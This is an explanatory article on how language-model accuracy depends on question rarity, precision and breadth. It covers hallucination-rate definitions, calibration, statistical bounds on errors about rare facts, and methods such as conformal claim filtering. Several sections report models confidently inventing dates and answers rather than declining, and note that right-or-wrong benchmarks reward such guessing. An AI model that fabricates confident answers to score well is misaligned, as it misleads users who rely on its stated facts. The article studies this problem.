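# How the reliability of language models varies with the breadth and specificity of a question, and whether users can predict it

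## What "broad", "specific" and "reliable" mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on large amounts of text, including books and web pages, and products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use it to answer questions. How often the answers are right depends a good deal on the question. A model may write a sound page about the French Revolution but misdate one event, or get a date right but leave four names out of a list of twenty. "Broad" and "specific" can each mean several things, and "reliable" can mean several more, so it is too simple to say that models are better at broad questions than at specific ones, or the other way round.

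### Four properties of a question

Take major depression, and four questions that someone might type into a chatbot:

- What is major depression, and how do doctors treat it?
- What percentage of American adults had a major depressive episode in 2021?
- How many patients did the Swiss psychiatrist Roland Kuhn describe in his 1957 report on the antidepressant imipramine?
- Which drugs has the US Food and Drug Administration approved for major depression?

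The opening question is a synthesis question, meaning that a good answer has to combine many facts into one overview. Most people would call the other three "specific", but they are hard for different reasons. The percentage has to be exact. Kuhn's patient count is also a single number, but very few pages mention it. The approved drugs are individually well known, but naming all of them is difficult.

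Topic rarity is how little people have written about a subject, and so how seldom it appears in training data. The subject here is the specific thing the question asks about, which is often much narrower than the general topic. For example, a question about Kuhn's report falls under depression, which people have written about extensively, but they have written far less about the report itself. A few subjects attract a huge amount of writing, while a very large number attract only a little each. A question about one of these less-covered subjects is called a long-tail question.

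Answer precision is how exact the answer has to be. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) point out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to "When was Barack Obama born?" They also asked ChatGPT several times for the birth date of Mark Bils, an economist. It gave the correct year, 1958, each time, but gave the day as March 22, May 19 and August 15, apparently guessing.

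It is possible to put a number on precision. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, start from a window of 1,000 years and score a correct date by how far it narrows that window, on a logarithmic scale. For an answer that leaves a span of *w* years, the score is

$$G = \frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000 \times 365)}$$

A correct day scores 1, a correct year about 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. Declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1 however vague it is. A model that is certain of the year therefore raises its expected score by giving the exact day only if the day is more than about 77% likely to be right. Below that, the expected loss from a wrong day is greater than the expected gain from a right one. The threshold depends on the penalty, and someone filling in a form that requires a full date may have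 no use for a year.

Breadth is the number of separate facts or aspects a complete answer must cover. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) contrasts the narrow question "What is the birth date of Martin Luther King?" with the broad request "Tell me everything you know about Martin Luther King". Breadth differs from vagueness, since a request for the list of approved drugs is broad even though every item on the list is exact.

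Prompt specificity is how much detail the prompt gives about what the person wants and in what context. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* notes that "Where is Rochester?" has no definite answer because the United States alone has more than twenty Rochesters. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of factual recall built by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It shows how software revised the ambiguous question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. This made the prompt more specific without changing the required precision, because both versions ask for the name of one case.

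The four properties can vary independently:

| Question | Topic rarity | Answer precision | Breadth | Prompt specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On what day was Barack Obama born? | Low | High | One fact | High |
| In which decade was the economist Mark Bils born? | High | Low | One fact | High |
| Tell me everything you know about Martin Luther King. | Low | Left open | Very many facts | Low |
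| Tell me everything you know about Mark Bils. | High | Left open | Many facts | Low |
| Which drugs has the FDA approved for major depression? | Low | High | Dozens of items | Fairly high |
| Where is Rochester? | Low | Left open | One fact | Low |

People tend to ask for overviews of famous subjects and for dates and figures about obscure ones. If a model makes more errors on the dates and figures, this comparison cannot show whether the subject's obscurity or the question's precision caused them. Separating the two requires an experiment that holds one fixed and varies the other.

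### Recall from training and search on the web

A model working without search can draw only on its parameters, the many numbers that developers adjust during training until the model predicts the training text well. It answers by producing a likely continuation of the question, not by looking up an entry as in an encyclopedia. A fact that the training text repeated in many wordings influences that continuation far more than a fact that appeared twice. When the influence is weak, the model still produces text that reads like an answer. Yona and colleagues conjecture that this is partly what happened with Bils, and that the model gave a full date because that format was common in its training text, even though it could have given the year correctly.

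With web search, software fetches pages and adds their text to the prompt, so the model has to find and read a statement instead of remembering it. A fact's rarity then matters mainly because it affects whether a suitable page exists and whether the search finds it. The model can also fail in new ways. It may choose a bad query, use a page about a different Rochester, or stop searching when the list is two-thirds complete. Remembered knowledge still matters, since a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question to search efficiently, as Jackson and colleagues observe. Their test withholds all tools, whereas *WideSearch* (2025) gives models a search tool and asks them to collect information on a large scale. A score on one kind of test is weak evidence of performance on the other.

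### Three ways to score an answer

The diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association lists nine symptoms of a major depressive episode. Suppose someone asks a model for all nine and it replies, "The symptoms are low mood, loss of interest, disturbed sleep, fatigue and panic attacks." Four of these five claims are right, but panic attacks are not on the list.

Claim accuracy is the share of claims in an answer that are true, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. Coverage is the share of the facts needed for a complete answer that the answer contains, here 4 out of 9, or 44%. Whole-answer success means that every required item is present and correct, so this reply scores zero. These differences matter because claim accuracy does not count omissions, and one of the five missing symptoms is recurrent thoughts of death or suicide.

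Researchers often call claim accuracy "factual precision", which is easily confused with the precision of an answer. The usual procedure, which *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out formally, is to split the answer into short statements, check each against an outside source such as Wikipedia or a web search, and divide the number of supported statements by the total. A true statement therefore counts against the model if the source doesn't mention it. Giordano and Razniewski label claims that their sources contradict separately from claims that the sources neither support nor contradict, but only supported claims count towards the score.

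Coverage is harder to measure because somebody has to decide what a complete answer contains. The manual lists the nine symptoms, but there is no standard list of facts for an overview of depression, and two good overviews may include rather different ones. One workaround is to set a target number of facts, *K*, and give full marks to any answer with at least *K* supported claims. The reply above would then score 44% if *K* is nine and 100% if *K* is four, and every supported claim would count equally, important or not. *LongRecall* (2025) instead uses a reference set of facts and counts how many of them the answer contains or implies. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also weights the reference facts by relevance and salience, so an answer would lose more marks for omitting suicidal thoughts than for omitting a minor detail.

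Measured coverage depends heavily on the choice of reference set. Giordano and Razniewski extract about 110 reference facts per subject from Wikipedia and web search results, but in their standard prompt they tell the model that a less popular subject may warrant only five or ten facts. This makes low coverage almost inevitable and helps explain how GPT-5 Nano, a small model, could have 92.8% claim accuracy but 8.9% coverage.

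Whole-answer success, the strictest measure, can mean either that the reply includes every required item or that it matches the reference answer exactly. If the reply had named all nine symptoms and added panic attacks, it would have passed the first version, with coverage of 100% and claim accuracy of 90%, but failed the second. *DeepWideSearch* (2025), a test in which models fill in tables from the web, requires an exact match with its reference table. It also reports scores for single rows and cells, which is sensible because small error rates per item compound quickly over a long table. For a question with a one-fact answer, the three measures give nearly the same result, except on near misses such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8, which Jackson and colleagues count as partially correct.

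### Two hallucination rates

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Developers and testers use "hallucination rate" for at least two different quantities.

One is the share of claims that are false, which is simply claim accuracy subtracted from 100%. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results on real ChatGPT conversations, puts it at 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The other is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed instead of declining. Jackson and colleagues calculate it as

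$$\text{guessing-based rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{declined}}$$

and report 81% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. So one family of models has a hallucination rate of 4.5% or 81%, depending on whom one asks. The definitions do not account for the whole gap. OpenAI used everyday conversations with web browsing, and Jackson and colleagues used expert-level questions with no tools.

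An invented example isolates the effect of the definition. Two models face the same 100 questions, and each answer consists of one claim.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of claims that are false | Share of non-correct questions guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 100% |
| Model B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 23% | 20% |

Model A does well on one rate and as badly as possible on the other. Of its stated answers, 90% are true, against 77% for Model B. But when Model A lacks the answer it always makes one up, while Model B usually declines. The guessing-based rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the test, LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate (8%), listed just behind two of Google's Gemini 4 models. Judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion parameters.

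Abstention, or declining to answer, explains much of this, and some models abstain far more often than others. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, gpt-5-thinking-mini declines 52% of the questions on a test of short factual answers, and o4-mini declines 1%. Jackson and colleagues try to balance correct answers against errors with an index that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and gives zero for abstentions. They acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have come fourth among the 36 they tested.

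Other sources use different denominators. *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides by all responses. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a matching description of 38.8% of the subjects, but their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7% because Llama declined more often. Dividing by the non-matching responses instead gives roughly 49% and 96%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts a response as hallucinated if it contains any error, and applies that rule to conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes, so its rates are well above those in ordinary use.

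People outside the company sometimes cannot tell which rate a figure represents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the same model, lists 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark" that it does not define. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the figure dropped to 2% in a later version of the page and then returned to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers told her that the system card did not give the number of test items. A hallucination rate is not much use for comparing models without a denominator and a description of the questions.

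### Calibration and discrimination

An unreliable source is less of a problem if it signals when it may be wrong. A model's confidence in an answer can mean the percentage it states, the probability it assigns to the words of the answer, or how often it repeats the answer when asked again. There are two separate ways to judge any of these measures.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The standard measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, give it as

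$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The procedure sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Within each bin, it calculates the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that are correct. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A score of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

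Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

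Now suppose a model answers ten questions, five on well-known subjects and five on obscure ones, and gives every answer 70% confidence. It gets all five of the well-known ones right and two of the obscure ones, or seven out of ten. All the answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so expected calibration error is zero. But the confidence scores can't help anyone find the three wrong answers, because they are all the same. There are 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, every pair is a tie, and counting a tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.5. The model is also 30 points underconfident on the well-known subjects and 30 points overconfident on the obscure ones, which cancel out in the average. *CALIBER* (2026) warns about this case, in which a model that always predicts its own average accuracy appears well calibrated.

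Confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly while being badly calibrated. Suppose the model gives 99% confidence to its seven right answers and 95% to its three wrong ones. Its average confidence is 97.8% and its accuracy is 70%, so its expected calibration error is about 0.28, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. A user who knew that 95% from this model means "probably wrong" could discard every error, but most users will read 95% as near certainty.

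Some researchers also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends it because always predicting the overall average can push expected calibration error towards zero but does not minimise the Brier score. Lower scores are better, with zero the best possible. The flat 70% model scores 0.21, while the model with perfect discrimination scores 0.27, so the Brier score does not replace AUROC for someone who mainly wants to know which answers to check.

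The same measures apply to people's estimates of whether a model's answer is correct. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They then computed calibration error and discrimination for both the participants' estimates and the model's own confidence.

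## Mathematical arguments about rare facts and long answers

Several mathematical arguments predict how accuracy should change with the rarity of a fact and with the length and precision of an answer. They derive these predictions from assumptions, without testing a model, and each argument makes at least one assumption that is doubtful for real models.

### Facts that appear only once

Suppose the training text contains a million mentions of people's birthdays. Einstein's appears many times, but 200,000 of the mentions, or 20%, are of birthdays that appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. If someone collected one more mention from the same kind of source, how likely is it that the training text lacks that birthday?

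The answer is about 20%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If you remove one of the million mentions at random, there is a 20% chance that its birthday appears nowhere among the rest, because 20% of the mentions are of birthdays mentioned only once. The next mention should have about the same chance of being a birthday that hasn't appeared before.

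Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower bound on false statements. Their argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A good predictor has to allow for facts it has not seen, so about 20% of the birthday statements it generates will concern birthdays absent from its training text. But it has no way to tell which date is right, and each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be false. In general, with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

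$$\text{false share} \ge \text{one-off share} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. Miscalibration has a special meaning here. It measures how far the model's probabilities for statements depart from the frequency of such statements in real text, whereas calibration in the usual sense compares confidence with accuracy.

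This version of the bound is useless for birthdays, because the third term is 300/364, or 82%, far more than the 20% it is subtracted from. It is useful only for facts with far more false versions, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) fixed this problem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and extended the argument to models that answer questions and may decline. OpenAI had released an earlier version of the paper in 2025 as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

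Their proof treats the model as a judge. The judge calls a date valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, and it faces a test made up half of true birthdays and half of random false ones. If a birthday was absent from training, a calibrated model has no reason to prefer any date, so the true one gets about 1/365 and the judge wrongly rejects it. Such birthdays make up 20% of the true half, or 10% of the whole test. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false answers is at least twice its error rate as a judge, minus small corrections, which brings the figure back to 20%. The full bound for arbitrary facts is

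$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where err is the share of all responses that are false, sr is the share of the *N* training examples that are one-offs, |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and δ is miscalibration. With sr at 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee a false share of about 8%, and 100 million guarantee 18%. The bound is also nearly tight: with 100 million examples, a calibrated model exists whose false share is no more than about 20.1%.

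The model may have memorised every birthday that appears only once in the training text. These one-offs only help to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the text, and the unavoidable errors fall on the missing ones. The 20% is an average that assumes users ask about each subject as often as it comes up in the training text, so someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

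In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations. The share of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of one-off facts. They then deliberately worsened the model's calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the share of false statements. This also fits the bound, because miscalibration is one of the terms subtracted in it.

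### How a model can escape the bound

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. The theorem permits this because such a model predicts text very poorly, so δ is large. A more useful exception, which OpenAI describes, is a program that answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and declines everything else. Adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough, because the theorem already allows for such text. It would teach a model how often writers decline, but the model needs to decline when the model itself lacks the fact.

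Developers can teach this in post-training, the later stage in which they adjust a pretrained model's behaviour. Search can also help by supplying the missing fact when someone asks, whereas the bound assumes that the model has only its training examples. If the search finds nothing useful, the model must still guess or decline.

The biggest objection is that the theorem covers only arbitrary facts, and some notorious errors don't involve them. Models have often invented references, for example, even though books and articles usually appear many times in training text, on publishers' pages, CVs and reference lists. Kalai and Vempala conclude that those errors are not statistically necessary, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may just store titles less reliably than a database. Rarity is therefore only one cause of error, and the bound does not guarantee accuracy on common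 facts.

The bound also leaves open whether a model could avoid falsehoods just by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, a model that gives up calibration still produces falsehoods unless it only repeats statements from its training data. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from that data. If true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and nothing distinguishes the unseen true ones from the unseen false ones, then almost every new statement the model produces is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data does not help as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

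That result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned arithmetic can add two numbers it has never seen together, producing a true statement that was not in its training data. Even for names and places there are usually some clues. For example, a surname may hint at a country of birth.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

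Models can learn to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they still guess because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a 10% chance of getting each of the others right. It scores 60 if it declines the other 40. If it guesses, it scores 64 on average but also gives an average of 36 false answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

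The incentive to guess is stronger on multiple-choice tests than on open questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a blind guess always raises the expected score on a multiple-choice test, since it has a one-in-four chance of being right when there are four options. On an open question, a guess helps only if the model has at least some information about the answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. If a right answer earns one point, declining earns zero and a wrong answer costs *L* points, then a model that is right with probability *q* should answer when

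$$q - L(1-q) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of one point sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of three at 75% and a penalty of nine at 90%.

They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple remedy for guessing, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines if they don't. Without a stated rule, the remedy cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Once the prompt stated a one-point penalty, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores too.

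The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that smaller models hardly respond to the penalty. He tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by less than one percentage point when it should have raised it, so the models seem to have responded to the wording rather than the penalty.

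Lack of self-knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer, and they still averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

The incentive argument is also incomplete, because it shows that the usual scoring encourages guessing but not how much of any model's guessing the scoring caused. Developers who faced the same benchmarks produced both o4-mini, which almost never declined to answer OpenAI's short factual questions, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined to answer about half of them.

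### How errors compound

A long answer gives a model more chances to go wrong. If an answer contains *n* claims, and each is right with probability *q* independently of the others, the probability that all are right is *q* to the power *n*. A table with ten facts about each of 17 companies has 170 cells. At 99% accuracy per cell, the chance of a perfect table is 0.99 to the power 170, or about 18%.

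| Accuracy per claim | All right, 10 claims | All right, 50 claims | All right, 170 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 84% |

To have an even chance of a perfect table, the model would need 99.6% accuracy per cell.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because errors often come in groups. If a model confuses one company with another of the same name, all ten cells in that row may be wrong. If every row is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and accuracy per cell is still 99%, the chance that all 17 rows are right is 84%. If the whole table is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance that it is right is 99%.

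Errors can also be spread more evenly than chance would produce. If every table had one or two wrong cells, averaging 1.7, accuracy per cell would again be 99%, but no table would be perfect. So when 99% of claims are correct, the share of answers with no errors can be anywhere from zero to 99%.

Differences between subjects also affect the share of tables that are perfect, even if the errors within each table are independent. Suppose a model has 100% accuracy per cell on well-known companies and 98% on obscure ones, and users ask about each equally often. The average accuracy is still 99%, but all the tables on well-known companies and about 3% of the rest are perfect, which is 52% overall. Putting the average accuracy into the formula would give only 18%.

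For any pattern of dependence, the exact rule is

$$P(\text{all right}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{claim } i \text{ right} \mid \text{all earlier claims right})$$

Errors that follow from an earlier error therefore lower claim accuracy without changing the chance of a perfect answer, because the first error already rules one out. For example, a model might get a birth year wrong and then work out the wrong age. How often one error leads to another in practice has to be measured by experiment.

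Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, checked every claim in 50 biographies written by GPT-4, then a leading model. Only about 25–30% of the biographies were free of false or unverifiable claims, compared with 78% of GPT-4's answers to 50 questions that people had typed into Google. The formula predicts a lower share for the biographies, but the number of claims was not the only difference, since some of the biographies were about little-known people, such as the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore.

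Whether an answer needs to be perfect also depends on its use. One wrong cell in 170 could be dangerous in a table of drug doses, but a reader who wants a general impression of 17 companies may never notice such an error.

### Who chooses the facts

The formula treats accuracy per claim as fixed, but it can vary with the breadth of the question. The model can answer a request for an overview with the facts it is most reliable on, while a narrow question requires a particular fact that the model may not have learned.

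Suppose there are 20 facts about a subject that someone might want. A model has a 99% chance of stating each of the five best-known facts correctly, 90% for each of the next ten, and 40% for each of the five most obscure. Now compare three requests, treating errors as independent:

- A narrow question asks for one of the 20 facts, picked at random.
- An open question asks for an overview with any ten facts, and the model chooses the five best-known and five of the next ten.
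- An exhaustive question asks for all 20.

| | Narrow question | Open overview | Exhaustive list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim accuracy | 80% | 94.5% | 80% |
| Whole-answer success | 80% | 56% | 0.3% |
| Share of the 20 facts stated correctly | 4% | 47% | 80% |

The model's knowledge is the same in all three cases. Its claims are more accurate in the overview than in answers to the narrow question because the overview leaves out obscure facts. But the overview is more likely to contain an error somewhere, because ten claims have to be right instead of one. The exhaustive list is also broad, but it has to include the obscure facts, so claim accuracy falls back to 80%, and a perfect answer becomes very unlikely.

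Das and Srivastava's argument is related to the bound on rare facts. In their terms, an open question lets a model keep innovation low by repeating familiar statements, but a model asked a narrow question about a fact missing from training can only guess or decline.

The example assumes that the model uses its freedom well, but it often may not. A biography normally starts with a date and place of birth, so a model may supply them whether or not it can give them correctly. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy included an exact birth date and three nominations for a literary award. Nobody had asked for these details, and the researchers' method later removed them as too doubtful.

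The advantage can also disappear if people pick their narrow questions differently. In the example, the model correctly answers a question about one of the five best-known facts 99% of the time, which beats the overview on both measures. And if a model knows only two facts about an obscure person but writes a biography with ten claims, a narrow question about either of those facts would be much safer than a request for the biography.

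### Vaguer answers

A model that can't give the exact answer may still be able to give an approximate one. In 1995 Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster described a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness in human judgement. A wide estimate is more likely to contain the true figure, but it gives the listener less information. For example, "some time in the last thousand years" is a safe answer to almost any question about a modern birthday, but it is too broad to be useful.

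GRANOLA QA, the method that Yona and colleagues introduced, scores the two separately. Each question has a list of correct answers ordered from most to least exact. The Guildhall School of Music and Drama, for instance, has its headquarters in the Barbican Centre, in London and in the UK. An answer is accurate if it matches any level. If the most exact level it matches is number *i*, its informativeness is

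$$e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

and a wrong answer or a refusal scores zero. With λ at 0.5, the three answers about the school would score 1, 0.61 and 0.37. On this measure, a model that is certain of "London" should name the building only if it is more than 61% sure of it. The comparable threshold on Ellinger and Groh's scale for dates, which also penalises errors, was 77%.

Yona and colleagues applied this to 12,452 questions and two versions of Google's PaLM 2 model. With ordinary answers, accepting the vaguer levels raised accuracy by only about five percentage points, because the models nearly always gave an exact answer, right or wrong. They then sampled several answers and asked a model to state what the answers had in common. For example, ChatGPT's conflicting birth dates for Mark Bils become "1958". With this method, accepting vaguer answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points.

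They also compared the method with an instruction to say "I don't know". For the smaller PaLM 2 model, both approaches cut wrong answers from 50% to roughly 36%. The instruction worked by making the model decline 20% of the questions. With the combined answers, the model declined only 7%, and the share of correct but less exact answers rose from about 5% to 20%. However, subtracting the other categories from 100% implies that exact correct answers fell from about 45% to 37%, so the model sometimes gave a vague answer when it could have given a precise one.

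The difference was largest for obscure subjects. Accuracy on the exact answer fell steeply as subjects became less popular, but for the larger model, accuracy at any level eventually levelled off. One reading is that the model has less detailed knowledge of obscure subjects, and exact-answer tests don't detect that knowledge. But vaguer answers are also easier to guess, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. A model could guess that someone was born in Russia from a Russian-sounding name, without any other information about the person.

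### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto apply the same idea to long answers. Their method, conformal factuality, makes an answer less specific by deleting its least certain claims, and it comes with a guarantee about what is left. It works as follows:

1. Have the model answer a set of *n* sample questions, and split each answer into claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, for example by generating five more answers and counting how many contain the same claim.
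3. Check the claims by hand, and find the lowest cutoff for each answer at which only true claims remain, there and at every higher cutoff.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the *n* cutoffs from lowest to highest, and take the one in position ⌈(*n*+1)(1−α)⌉, rounding up.
5. For each new question, delete every claim that scores below this cutoff and join the rest into a shorter answer.

With 50 sample questions and α at 20%, step 4 selects the 41st cutoff. The guarantee relies on the new question coming from the same mix as the sample questions. If so, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 possible positions among the others. It falls at or below the 41st with probability 41/51, or just over 80%. In general,

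$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{all remaining claims are true}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, because the method can delete more claims to reach the target, and an empty answer counts as correct. It therefore covers accuracy but not usefulness, which must be measured separately. For GPT-4's biographies, the method raised the share with no false claims to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For the Google questions, it raised the share of answers with no false claims by about 15 percentage points by removing a quarter of the claims.

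The method's weakness is that its 80% target is an average over the mix of questions. If half the questions are about famous landmarks and half about obscure inventions, the method could meet its target with 95% of the landmark answers free of errors but only 65% of the invention answers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with categories named "Inventions" and "Landmarks". A single cutoff met the target overall but did not match it closely within each category. A cutoff that adapts to the question came closer.

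*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can provide an exact guarantee for every individual question from a finite sample without strong assumptions. Intuitively, the sample would need many examples of every kind of question, and it may contain none of the rare ones. Guarantees for chosen groups of questions are more realistic. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that covers subgroups of prompts, which helps if someone has defined the relevant subgroup.

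The average also changes if the mix of questions does. If nine out of ten users start asking about inventions, the share of answers without errors in the example above drops from 80% to 68%, although neither the model nor the cutoff has changed. Moon saw a similar problem with a simpler confidence cutoff for short answers. He set it using trivia questions and applied it to questions about subjects ranging from popular to obscure. With a stated threshold of 75%, the cutoff scored worse than telling the model that it could abstain.

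## Tests of recall from well-known to obscure topics

If the arguments about rare facts are right, a model will make more errors on subjects that few people have written about. Researchers test this by asking models, without search, about subjects from famous to obscure and comparing accuracy with a measure of how much text exists on each subject. Accuracy usually falls as topics get rarer, but the size of the drop depends on the model and the information requested. Models also miss many details about very famous subjects.

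### Counting documents and page views

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched training text for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Hungary and Budapest for a question about Hungary's capital. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, across several sets of questions and in models with up to 176 billion parameters. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in their training text.

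Most developers keep their training text private, so later tests usually estimate how often a subject appears in it from a stand-in. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views. They used entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build PopQA, a set of questions about some 11,000 subjects. Models that answered without search were reliable only on popular subjects.

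Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, counted mentions of a subject directly instead of using page views to estimate its frequency. They labelled mentions of about 7 million subjects in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", and trained small models on that text alone. The models correctly answered 66% of the PopQA questions whose subject and answer often appear together, but only 7.4% of all PopQA questions. SmolLM2-1.7B, a somewhat larger model trained on far more text, scored 73% and 14.9%. These models are tiny by current standards, so we can infer little about ChatGPT or Claude from the percentages. But the gap between common and rare facts remains when mentions are counted directly, so it is not just an artefact of using page views.

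### Open requests about popular and obscure subjects

Each PopQA question covers one fact. In June 2026, Giordano and Razniewski instead asked three models for all the information they had on each of 600 subjects, in three groups of 200. They measured a subject's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata.

| | Fewer than 20 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more statements |
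|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, claim accuracy | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4, coverage | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, claim accuracy | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coverage | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, claim accuracy | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, coverage | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4 included more of the reference facts about popular subjects, but its claims were about equally accurate in all three groups. A model that can choose which facts to include can keep its claims accurate by making fewer of them, so obscurity mostly increased GPT-5.4's omissions. DeepSeek V3.2 included about as many of the reference facts as GPT-5.4 but made many more claims that the sources did not support, and its claim accuracy was 12 points higher for the most popular group. Llama 4 Scout omitted more than 90% of the reference facts in every group.

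Part of the rise in coverage may come from the prompt, which suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects but far fewer for less popular ones. When Giordano and Razniewski varied these numbers in a separate experiment, asking for more facts raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 20.7% to 27.4%. This increase is only about half the difference in coverage between the least and most popular groups.

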